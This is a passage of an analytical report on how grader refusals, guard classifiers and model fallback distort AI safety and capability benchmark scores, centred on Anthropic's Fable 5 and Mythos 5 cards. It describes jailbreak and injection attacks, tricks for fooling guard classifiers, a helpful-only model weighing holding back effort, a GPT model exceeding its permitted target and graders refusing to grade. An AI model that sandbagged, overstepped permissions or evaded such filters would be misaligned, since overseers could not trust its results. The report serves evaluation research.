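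Some providers return more specific codes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists separate codes for prohibited content, sensitive personal information, a citation filter and the safety filter that customers can adjust. It also lists a code for an unspecified reason, and a tester who receives that one knows no more about the cause than LatchBio did.

LatchBio responded by testing freely available classifiers in isolation, and found another kind of unusable output. When WildGuard received long genetic sequences, it sometimes repeated a phrase over and over or printed an invented sequence instead of answering yes or no. A system that blocks only on a clear "yes" would let those prompts through, while one that requires a clear "no" would stop them. WildGuard's measured accuracy on such prompts would therefore depend partly on how someone else chose to handle unclear answers.

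### Graders that decline to grade

Most graders are language models, and many have had safety training. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared several models as graders of responses from DBRX Instruct, an open model, to HarmBench's harmful prompts. GPT-4o graded every response, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 72.8%. One response it declined to grade was a passage of homophobic abuse.

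Claude refused to grade mainly when the test was hard and the tested model weak, which is where the responses were more harmful. DBRX's result on HarmBench was the second-worst for any model on any test, so leaving out the ungraded quarter would probably have made one of the least safe models look safer. Partly for this reason, the team chose GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as graders. Llama also failed occasionally, but only because it formatted its verdict wrongly, and the team reduced these failures by changing the requested format.

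In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) measured how grader refusals affect results. They attacked Vicuna-7B, a small open model, with each of seven safeguards in turn and with none. Their grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. That is only 3%, but 197 of the 240 came from the most successful attack they tried, which assembles fluent sentences around a harmful request. Vicuna had not refused in any of the 240, and these responses were about as long as the ones the grader scored.

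A second grader, from a different developer, labelled all 240 responses that the first had refused to score and judged 167 of them harmful. Counting the 240 as safe would have understated the fluent attack's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence affected by the first grader's refusals. With no safeguard, for example, the rate would have dropped from 74% to 66%. Five of the seven safeguards changed the 74% rate by no more than 2 points, so the scoring rule would have changed the measured rate more than most of the defences did.

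The seventh safeguard, a guard classifier, lost no responses to grader refusals because it blocked nearly everything before the grader saw it, so its measured rate was 3% under any scoring rule. If the undefended model's ungraded responses had counted as safe, the classifier's benefit over that model would have appeared to be 63 points instead of 71.

Leaving out the ungraded responses would have distorted the result much less within a single condition. For the undefended model it gives about 73%, close to the 74% from the second grader's labels, because the responses the first grader refused were only slightly more likely to be harmful than the others from the same attack. Leaving them out is riskier when all the attacks are pooled, since most of the lost responses come from the attack that worked best. The second grader's labels are also uncertain. One author labelled the 197 responses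 without seeing the grader's labels and agreed with it on 77%. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also report the results of counting every ungraded response as safe and of counting every one as harmful, which are 66% and 75% for the undefended model.

The same kind of selection occurs when testers discard a model's refusals and analyse only its answers. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening layer for AI systems that design genetic material, tested several models on 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless items. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin items and 18 of the harmless ones. Toxin items made up half of the test but only 26% of those Opus answered (29 of 111), so an accuracy rate for its answers describes a much easier mix. DeepSeek-v4-flash refused nothing, but its record has only 141 of the 200 calls, and the data file doesn't show whether the missing ones were toxin or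 harmless items, so readers can't use it to check whether the loss was random.

### Refusal and harm as separate labels

A tester who has counted refusals might be tempted to treat every other response as harmful. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, avoid this. They trained open models on harmful examples to remove their refusals, tested defences against such training, and scored the responses in two ways. A text pattern identified explicit refusals, and Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response was safe. The two scores disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 responses, or about one in ten. (The paper prints the first number as 9.653, evidently a misprint.)

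In 92% of the disagreements, the response matched no refusal pattern but Llama Guard rated it safe. Many of these responses warned the user instead of declining. In one group of 535, two thirds contained an explicit legal or ethical warning.

A disagreement rate of one in ten can still matter, because the disagreements can be concentrated in the condition being tested. With one defence in place, OLMo-2-13B refused at most 1% of harmful requests after the harmful training. Counting every non-refusal as harmful would give a harm rate of at least 99%. Llama Guard rated between 23% and 63% of the responses unsafe, depending on the training run, compared with 89% to 95% without the defence. Someone measuring only refusals would have missed nearly all of the defence's effect.

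Some guard models make the opposite mistake of classifying a harmful response as safe because it contains a refusal. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, inserted short refusals into harmful responses and left the harmful text unchanged. When they put a phrase such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" at the start, WildGuard's verdict changed from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the harmful responses. Unrelated sentences in the same place changed the verdict on only 0.7%. WildGuard had detected just 67.4% of the harmful responses before the insertions, so the refusal phrases reversed more than half of its correct detections.

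The likely cause is WildGuard's training data, in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". Two guards trained on a collection with more varied safe responses changed only about 5% of their verdicts, close to their rates for unrelated sentences. The guards differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't settle the cause. But the wording of the phrase matters, since "I cannot" alone changed 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and the full sentence "I cannot fulfill your request" changed 21.4%. Feng and colleagues also reduced the error without retraining, by suppressing a small set of internal components. Across seven guards, this cut the average rate for phrases at the start of a response from 16.4% to 3.4%.

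Models also produce such mixed responses without anyone inserting a phrase, as InternVL3 did. A guard model with this fault, used as a grader, will label some of them safe and lower the measured harm rate. Llama Guard 3, which Lee and colleagues used, also has the fault. If a response opened with a refusal and then complied, their text pattern would count it as a refusal and Llama Guard 3 might rate it safe. The two scores would then agree, so refusal and safety could actually diverge on more than 9,653 responses.

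## The same model tested with and without its filters

Outside testers usually have to infer a filter's effect from stored answers, but a model's developer can switch the filter off and rerun the test. Anthropic did this for part of the system card it published in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model with identical weights.

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend important software, and Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that flag four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and frontier AI development. A flagged prompt can go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic first used a different method for AI development, but replaced it within days. The difference between the two configurations' scores on the same prompts is an estimate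 of the filters' effect.

In the cybersecurity filter, a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Unlike the input classifier in the thousand-prompt example, this filter can interrupt a long task partway through.

### What happens to a flagged prompt

The outcome depends on where the user sent the prompt. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 answers automatically and the user gets a notice. The API blocks the prompt by default and returns a refusal with a category attached. The developer can then retry the prompt on another model or opt in to automatic fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back and record the switch as an event in the session. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had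 answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

In the general formula, a flagged prompt therefore counts toward the blocked share, *b*, in the API and the rerouted share, *r*, in the apps. If the filter flags a harmless biology question by mistake, the API user gets a refusal, while the app user may get a good answer from Opus 4.8. A tester could report different over-refusal rates for the API and the apps, even though the weights and filters are the same.

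Anthropic chose a configuration for each kind of test:

| Tests in the June card | What Anthropic tested |
|---|---|
| Expert trials on chemical and biological weapons, and automated tests on known ones | An earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse |
| Automated tests of novel biological design | Mythos 5 |
| Hacking ability | Mythos 5, filters off |
| Attempts to get past the hacking filters | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar filters |
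| Prompts and conversations on usage-policy subjects | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 with and without the claude.ai system prompt |
| Malicious use of agents | Mythos 5, or a version trained not to refuse |
| Main audit of behaviour | Mythos 5 |
| Follow-up audit of misuse | Fable 5, with filters and fallback |
| Coding and other abilities | Mythos 5, Fable 5 or both |

Anthropic left Fable 5 out of the agent tests because including it "would conflate safeguards interventions with the model's own response". The Claude Code test still didn't measure the model alone, because it kept that product's system prompt. Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of malicious requests in that test. Fable 5's cybersecurity filter would probably also screen requests for the same malware, so the 9.75% that Mythos 5 didn't refuse is a poor estimate of how often Fable 5 users would succeed.

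### A safety test that the filters barely affect

Anthropic ran both configurations on its standard harmful and harmless prompts from 16 policy areas. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of the harmful requests. Fable 5, with its filters and model switching active but no system prompt, gave harmless responses to 96.94%. The over-refusal rates were 0.03% for Mythos 5 and 0.01% for Fable 5.

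With the filters, the model gave slightly more harmful responses and refused slightly less often, but the 0.15-point gap in harmless response rates is within the margin of error. The two rates have margins of 0.20 and 0.21 points, so the margin on their difference is about 0.29 points if the runs were independent. The election results illustrate this kind of variation, since none of the added filters targets elections. Mythos 5 gave no harmful answers to 300 harmful election prompts through the API, while Fable 5 gave two.

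The effect is small partly because the filters are narrow. The test includes subjects such as illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence, which the added classifiers don't target. If the filters flagged every prompt in two of the 16 areas, all areas were the same size, and each model's score didn't vary by area, an eighth of the prompts would go to Opus 4.8. Its harmless response rate on the whole set was 97.46%, only 0.37 points above that of Mythos 5, so rerouting would raise the overall score by about 0.05 points, which is too little to detect with these margins of error.

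Blocking the same eighth would raise the score by about 0.36 points, which might be barely noticeable. Even that estimate assumes the model answers harmful biology and hacking prompts as often as the others. If it already declines nearly all of them, most blocks are redundant, as many were in Karne's experiment.

Anthropic doesn't state how it counted the fallback answers. It describes model switching as active, but the column is headed "API", and the API blocks flagged prompts by default. It is therefore unclear whether flagged prompts were blocked or answered by Opus 4.8, and how many were flagged. If Opus 4.8 answered some of them and the grader scored those answers, part of the 96.94% comes from Opus 4.8.

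The published over-refusal rate is consistent with either way of handling flagged prompts. If blocks counted as refusals, the filters can have blocked only about one harmless prompt in 10,000. If flagged prompts went to Opus 4.8 instead, the filters could have flagged many more without noticeably changing the rate. Opus 4.8 refused only 0.35% of the harmless set, so at that rate, rerouting 3% of the prompts would add just 0.01 percentage points.

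A filter also has less harm to prevent when the model is already cautious, as with WildGuard in front of InternVL3. Anthropic tested a separate group of safeguards against indirect injection in coding tasks by running an automated attacker 200 times in each of 40 scenarios. For Opus 4.8 with thinking turned off, the safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 17.44% to 4.11%. For Mythos 5, the rate was 0.45% without safeguards and 0.41% with them. With safeguards, the number of Mythos 5 scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11, which Anthropic attributes to chance. Someone who tested the safeguards only on Mythos 5 might conclude that they don't work.

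### Tests on the subjects the filters cover

The filters had a larger effect on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test with 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a filter flagged the work and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task.

If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in the trials without a fallback, the whole 3.7-point loss came from about a fifth of the trials, where scores were roughly 18 points lower. That drop is much larger than the overall 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The stronger model may have had a larger advantage on the flagged tasks, or switching models partway through a task may itself lower scores. Some of the drop could also be noise. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects, the two configurations scored 80.3% and 80.0%.

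Fable 5's filters flagged nearly every attempt in hacking tests. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the filters flagged 407 of the 410 attempts Anthropic ran, each of up to 300 turns. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so it publishes no hacking scores for Fable 5.

That conclusion is plausible, but it is inferred from how often the filters fire. On average, they flagged an attempt only after 27 turns. If the stronger model's work up to that point stays in the conversation, Opus 4.8 might get further than it would from a fresh start. It has room to improve, since it reached an average of 5.56 of the test's 16 milestones, while Mythos 5 reached 10.75. A Fable 5 score with fallback on would show whether the conclusion is right.

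Anthropic ran Fable 5 with fallback in its follow-up audit of misuse. In each of about 440 investigations, a version of Opus 4.8 trained not to refuse had up to 50 actions to try to get harmful help from the tested system. One investigation could contain many conversations. Over half of the conversations with Fable 5 included a fallback to Opus 4.8. Overall, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or the other recent models.

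The result describes the system as deployed in early June. It can't be attributed to Fable 5's weights, because another model took part in most of the transcripts. In the main audit, which ran without the added filters, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 were about equally susceptible to misuse, so the filters probably explain much of Fable 5's advantage. It is less clear why handing requests to Opus 4.8 produced a better result than Opus 4.8 achieved behind its own filters. Separate scores for the two models' answers would help explain this.

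Fallbacks are much rarer in ordinary use. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback at all. That figure counts sessions while the audit's counts transcripts, but the main reason for the gap is surely the prompts. The audit used only instructions meant to elicit misuse, which most users aren't trying to do. The frequency also changes when Anthropic adjusts the filters. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

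An internal test of resistance to hacking requests shows the filters' effect most clearly. An automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 trained not to refuse, had up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short offensive task, such as exploiting a flaw or writing ransomware. When blocked, the attacker could rewind the conversation and try again, or split the task into innocent-looking pieces. It succeeded on 5% of tasks when the target was Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards.

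These comparisons are between deployed systems, and Anthropic gives no figure for Mythos 5 with the filters off. But other results in the card suggest that the filters caused most of the difference. Anthropic designed the tasks so that models like Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete them, and Mythos 5 is a better hacker than either. It is also no more cautious than Opus 4.8, since it refused slightly fewer malicious requests in Claude Code.

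The 5% probably excludes answers from the fallback model. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks when using Opus 4.8 directly, so it should have completed far more than 5% if Opus 4.8 had taken over after every flag. Anthropic describes blocks and rewinding in the test but no fallback, which matches the API's default. In the apps, an attacker might well finish many of these simple tasks with help from Opus 4.8, but that would be no better than choosing Opus 4.8 in the first place. The 5% is therefore a reasonable measure of access to the stronger model's hacking ability, though not of all the hacking help a Fable 5 user can get.

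### The system prompt as another layer

On ordinary safety prompts, the system prompt made a much larger difference than the filters did. With a near-final version of the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5's harmless response rate rose from 96.94% to 98.51%, which roughly halved the rate of harmful responses. Its over-refusal rate rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

The largest change came in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. A Claude model played a user according to a specification written by Anthropic's policy experts, and a grader checked whether the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 58% of conversations through the API with no system prompt, and in 96% on claude.ai.

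| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

The margins are wide because the test is small. A test of about 50 conversations would give a margin of 14 points. But Fable 5's range through the API (44% to 72%) is still well below its range on claude.ai (90% to 100%), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The added filters are also unlikely to explain it. They target other subjects, and Mythos 5, which lacks them, scored 54% through the API, which is indistinguishable from Fable 5's 58% with margins this wide.

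The order of the models also reverses. Sonnet 4.6 scores best of the three through the API and worst on claude.ai. The intervals overlap too much to establish either ranking firmly, but a company choosing a model by its claude.ai score could easily pick the one that does worst without that system prompt.

Anthropic's experts had found that the model sometimes gave users a diagnosis they hadn't mentioned or suggested substitutes for self-harm, and clinicians disagree about whether to suggest such substitutes. Before the release, Anthropic added instructions to the claude.ai system prompt to address these problems, and both became less frequent. There was less improvement in the model's tendency to agree that self-harm works as a way of coping, which Anthropic says it may need to correct in training. Because Anthropic wrote the new instructions in response to failures seen in testing, the 96%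 may be somewhat higher than the same prompt would achieve in new conversations with real people.

Developers who build products on the API don't get this prompt automatically. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable protection, but each product's result will depend on what its developer writes. A person in distress might therefore be using a product that scores close to either figure, or somewhere in between.

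System prompts don't improve every score. In long conversations about child safety, Fable 5's appropriate response rate rose from 88% to 96% on claude.ai, while Sonnet 4.6's fell from 92% to 85%. System prompts can also change while the model stays the same, and Anthropic warns that its Fable 5 results are a snapshot from early June. In a September card, Anthropic reports the same API score for Fable 5, 96.94%, but a claude.ai score of 99.54%, up from 98.51%. The harm rate on claude.ai had apparently fallen by two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations and doesn't say whether the system prompt had changed.

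### Capability tests with the safeguards off

Some tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack if it tried. A refusal in such a test can be mistaken for inability, as can a blocked hacking exercise that Inspect scores as zero. Anthropic found that some of its tests on known biological weapons had this problem. It ran them on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual tendency to refuse harmful requests.

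Turning off the filters is not always enough to measure what a model can do. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 met 67.1% of the success criteria, while the fully trained versions refused almost from the first turn. Testing a fully trained version without filters would have shown how reliably it refuses, but almost nothing about how well it could run a campaign. For the hacking tests, however, Anthropic used the ordinary Mythos 5 with the filters off, and it scored highly.

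A model trained not to refuse can still be reluctant to do harmful tasks. To check whether the helpful-only model was deliberately underperforming, Anthropic had another model grade 2,440 transcripts from capability tests, and a researcher read the nine that scored above a low threshold. In eight of them, the helpful-only model considered refusing or decided not to try very hard at part of a harmful task. Anthropic saw no sign that this made the results materially worse. It didn't directly compare the performance of the helpful-only model and the final Mythos 5, but it expected the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities.

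A score obtained with the filters off is a poor guide to what an ordinary Fable 5 user will receive. In a test on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The first figure applies to a vetted partner with the filters off, or to someone who has stolen the weights. A member of the public whose request triggers the filter gets either a block or help from Opus 4.8.

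That protection fails if someone gets past the filters. Within a few hours of receiving access, UK AISI's testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably a whole one. In a public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8 with similar filters, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks.

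### How later cards describe the tested model

In September 2026, Anthropic published a card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which again share their weights. The card states the configuration for each group of tests, but "Fable" means something different than it did in June, when Fable 5 had its classifiers and model switching active in the safety tests. Anthropic ran the September safety tests without the additional production safeguards, and for those tests the card uses the two new names interchangeably except where it distinguishes them. In those places, "Mythos 5.1" refers to the API without a system prompt and "Fable 5.1" to claude.ai with one.

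The results table breaks this rule by listing the API score of 94.67% under Fable 5.1, in the same column as Fable 5's 96.94%. Only one of these scores includes the added filters, so the 94.67% should be compared with Mythos 5's 97.09% instead. The mistake would be small here because the filters hardly affected the June score. The harmless response rate falls by 2.3 points from Fable 5's score and by 2.4 from Mythos 5's. In a hacking test, the same mistake could reverse the conclusion.

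The system prompt again mattered far more. Fable 5.1's harm rate was 5.33% through the API and 0.47% on claude.ai. Anthropic attributes most of the model's decline relative to Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. On these, the model often refused the explicit request but then gave related practical details. Many of these responses also discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still counted them as harmful.

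The configuration changes again in the September card's indirect injection tests, which include fallback to Opus 4.8. A further audit, with about 720 investigations per configuration, compares Fable 5.1 with all its filters and fallback against Mythos 5.1 with no fallback and every filter except the one for cybersecurity. Several of Fable 5.1's scores were slightly worse, which Anthropic attributes to the less well-behaved models that took over after a flag. This is the case in the general formula where *v* − *g* is negative. Anthropic adds that those models are also less capable of providing dangerous help, which a willingness score doesn't measure.

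The label's meaning changed in three months, so readers should not assume that a score for the later Claude Fable 5.2 was measured with or without the filters unless it comes with a description of the setup.

OpenAI's published results for its GPT-6 models need the same care. OpenAI labels the hacking results for GPT-6 Astra as reflecting "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration", so readers can tell that they don't apply to an ordinary account. In another comparison, OpenAI reports that when facing a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target it had permission to act on 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say there whether Astra had those safeguards. If it did, they could account for some of the improvement, and if it didn't, the whole improvement would come from the model.

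## How outside testers scored answers that came from a second model

Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, but outside testers had no access to Mythos 5. When they ran their usual benchmarks on Fable 5 in June 2026, the filters blocked some questions and sent others to Opus 4.8. Each tester had to decide how to score these questions.

Most of these benchmarks test ability, using exam questions and samples of professional work. They matter for safety measurement because nearly all of the questions are harmless. A filter that flags a chemistry question from a published exam has blocked legitimate work, and the fallback rate shows how often this happens with technical prompts. The scores also show how much of the stronger model's ability reaches the public. The filters are meant to limit that access in dangerous subjects.

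### Blended, strict and separated scores

Blended scoring counts a correct answer no matter which model gave it. Strict scoring counts every refusal or fallback as a failure, even if the second model's answer was right. Separated scoring includes only the tasks that the first model finished without a filter intervening.

Let *p* be the share of tasks that the first model finishes alone and *r* the share that the filters divert to the second model, so that *p* + *r* = 1. If the first model succeeds on a fraction *a* of its own tasks, and a fraction *c* of the diverted tasks end in success, then:

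blended score = (*p* × *a*) + (*r* × *c*)

strict score = *p* × *a*

separated score = *a*

The blended formula has the same form as the one for the deployed harm rate, with successes in place of harmful answers.

A blended score estimates the performance people get in Anthropic's apps, or through the API with fallback turned on. It is useful to a company that is choosing a product and doesn't care which model answers. But it is a poor measure of Fable 5 in subjects where Opus 4.8 gives most of the answers.

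A strict score counts only successes that the first model achieved without interruption, which makes it useful to anyone studying the filters. It also estimates what a developer gets from the API by default, where a flagged prompt returns no answer. A low strict score on a test of dangerous knowledge suggests that the filters work. On a harmless exam, the strict score reflects how much the filters interfere with legitimate questions. UK AISI's Inspect framework usually produces a strict score by default.

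A separated score is meant to measure the first model's own ability, so it mainly interests researchers who compare models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes filters that route many cybersecurity and biology queries to less capable models, so the choice between the rules still affects current scores.

### What the testers found in June

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its launch, in cooperation with Anthropic and with fallback turned on. Fallback sent about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis published a single score for the two models' combined answers, 64.9 on its ten-benchmark Intelligence Index, which was the highest of any model at the time.

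Fable 5's lead probably didn't depend on the scoring rule. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the filters diverted 9% of the questions to Opus 4.8, and the blended score was 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8's own score. The diverted questions contributed at most 9 points, so the strict score, which counts them as wrong, was at least 44%. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on them as on the whole exam, the strict score was about 49%, still higher than Opus 4.8's score.

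Vals AI, another independent tester, used the API and ran into many refusals, especially on biology and cybersecurity. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), it therefore had Opus 4.8 retry the refused tasks, which mainly affected four benchmarks. One was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI gave Fable 5 a blended score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, which ranked second, and a strict score of 55.56%, which ranked 94th.

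Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference, so the filters must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) includes a table that lists Opus 4.8 at 92% on the same benchmark. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the flagged questions, the filters flagged about 41% of the test and Fable 5 answered about 94% of the rest correctly, close to the 94.1% the table lists for Mythos 5. Fable 5 clearly doesn't know less science than 93 other models, but a developer who used the API without fallback would have received correct answers to only slightly more than half of these questions.

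Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% under the same rule change. An average over many subjects can hide a steep drop in one of them, so a reader who saw only the index would reasonably conclude that fallbacks hardly mattered.

The third set of results comes from *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks based on projects that specialists in 55 fields contributed from their own work. An agent carries out each task on a virtual machine, and a program checks the resulting files against a reference or a list of criteria. The testers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which switches to Opus 4.8 automatically, and reported that the filters intervened in about 35% of the tasks.

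Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without intervention. The pass rate was 17.6% on diverted tasks and 22.0% on all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on untouched tasks and 24.0% overall, while Opus 4.8 scored 15.8% on untouched tasks.

These figures are not quite consistent. If the filters had diverted 35% of the tasks, the combined rate would be 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that they diverted about 15%. The 35% may cover a different set of tasks or count interventions differently, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* doesn't explain the gap. The testers did not publish the strict score, which would be about 15% with the larger share and 19% with the smaller one.

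Fable 5's lower pass rate on diverted tasks is more likely due to the switch to a weaker model than to harder tasks. GPT-5.5's score rises from 23.8% to 24.0% when the diverted tasks are added, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of them. The diverted tasks were therefore no harder for GPT-5.5 than the others.

Some tests produced no score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of its results for GeneBench Pro, a test of genetics and quantitative biology, saying that the model refuses most of the questions. A blended score would probably have been close to Opus 4.8's 16%, since Opus 4.8 would have answered most of the questions.

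The same OpenAI comparison lists Fable 5 at 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, with no note about fallback. That figure almost certainly includes answers from Opus 4.8, given how far Vals AI's strict score fell. The comparison also lists Fable 5 at 40.5% on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI was probably quoting average scores, since the benchmark gives partial credit and GPT-5.5's score is likewise about twice its pass rate (46.9% against 24.0%). Again, a reader can't tell how the figure treats the diverted tasks.

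### Why the separated score is hard to interpret

In September 2026, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported blended and strict scores and the number of diverted tasks, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as the fallback models. On SRE Bench, a test of site reliability engineering (keeping computer services running), the filters diverted 195 of 262 tasks. The blended score was 22.90% (60 successes) and the strict score was 10.69% (28 successes). Fable 5.1 therefore passed 28 of the 67 tasks it finished alone, which gives a separated score of 42%.

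| Benchmark and model | Blended | Strict | Separated | Diverted tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 93.2% | 55.6% | about 94% (estimate) | 92% (assumed) |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | 22.0% | 15% to 19% (estimate) | 22.8% | 17.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% | 69.6% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% | 16.4% |

Fable 5.1's 42% on SRE Bench covers only the 67 of 262 tasks that the filters left alone. Those tasks may be easier than the rest, so the score may overstate how well the model would do on the whole test without filters. A tester could check by running Opus 5 by itself on all 262 tasks. If Opus 5 also did much better on those 67 than on the others, their content would explain part of Fable 5.1's high score.

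LatchBio had an extreme version of this problem when it ran Fable 5.1 on its biology benchmarks. On one of them, TxBench-PP, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks, so a single answer moves the separated score by 14 points. LatchBio found it difficult to make any numerical comparison with Opus 5 and instead described examples of better reasoning.

The remaining tasks also differed in subject from those the filters stopped. The filters nearly always stopped work on pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity, and they stopped some apparently safer work, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect the response to a drug. They never stopped questions about zebrafish, mice or other model organisms. A score based only on the remaining tasks would largely measure Fable 5.1's ability in the parts of biology that the filters don't stop.

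Whether a task remains can also depend on what the model does during it. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most of the refusals LatchBio recorded came after the model had started its analysis. In the median interrupted run, the model had already executed four commands and produced about 1,900 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). In 40% of these runs, the model had opened an .h5ad data file, which suggests that the file's contents sometimes triggered the filter.

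This kind of selection can bias the score in either direction. A run that goes wrong before reaching the sensitive data counts as a failure by the first model, while a run that reaches the data and triggers the filter is dropped from the denominator, even though it might have succeeded. That lowers the separated score. But long, difficult tasks give the filter more opportunities to intervene, so the remaining tasks may be shorter and easier, which would raise the score.

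The set of remaining tasks also depends on the harness, the program that runs the model as an agent. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Two testers running the same model on the same benchmark in different harnesses could therefore calculate their separated scores over quite different tasks. A fixed correction wouldn't help, because Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity.

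For Agents' Last Exam, the testers scored every model on only the tasks that Fable 5's filters left untouched. This makes the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 fairer because both are scored on the same tasks, but it doesn't measure how they would compare on the tasks the filters removed.

### Near-total refusal and an over-refusal rate of 0.01%

Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's system card for the same model gives an over-refusal rate of 0.01%, and both figures can be accurate.

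One reason is the choice of prompts. Anthropic's harmless prompts include several subjects that the added filters don't target, and even those about sensitive subjects needn't be technical. Vals AI's questions came from benchmarks that test specialist knowledge, which is much closer to what the filters look for. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that it had set Fable 5 to fall back on "most requests related to biology and chemistry", and that the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests. Vals AI's finding in biology is roughly consistent with that description.

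The counting rule can produce the same contrast even when the prompts are identical. Suppose a test has 10,000 harmless prompts, 100 of them are technical biology questions, and the filters flag all 100 and nothing else. If the API blocks them, the system refuses 100% of the biology questions and at least 1% of the whole set. If Opus 4.8 instead answers the same 100 flagged questions, and declines them at the 0.35% rate it had on Anthropic's harmless prompts, the expected number of refusals among them is less than one.

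Anthropic's card doesn't specify which rule produced the 0.01%. If the rule was blocking, the harmless set contained hardly any questions like Vals AI's. Under either rule, a biologist can't use the figure to predict how often Fable 5 would answer. The fallback rate on harmless prompts, broken down by subject, would be more useful.

Even a breakdown by subject might be too coarse for cybersecurity. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) tested the model in Claude Code on 200 tasks repairing real security flaws and found no refusals. But the filters flagged nearly every attempt at ExploitBench, Anthropic's test with Chrome flaws. Someone who tested only repairs could conclude that the filters cause no trouble for cybersecurity work.

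Compagna's count of zero may leave out some fallbacks to Opus 4.8. Compagna inspected the conversations for blocks and warnings about cybersecurity, but doesn't mention searching for the separate log event in which Claude Code recorded a switch to that model. The finding that there were no outright refusals is more reliable.

### Sessions, tasks and tokens

Artificial Analysis reported a fallback rate of about 8% of tasks, alongside Anthropic's estimate of under 5% of sessions. Benchmarks appear to trigger the filters somewhat more often than ordinary use does, but the two rates have different units.

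A session counts once if any request in it causes a fallback. If each request independently had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of ten-request sessions (1 − 0.995¹⁰) would have at least one fallback. A typical exam question takes only one request, so the 9% rate on Humanity's Last Exam should be compared with the 0.5% rate per request. On these assumptions, an exam request would be about 18 times as likely to trigger a fallback as a session request, whereas a comparison with the 4.9% session rate would suggest it was only about twice as likely.

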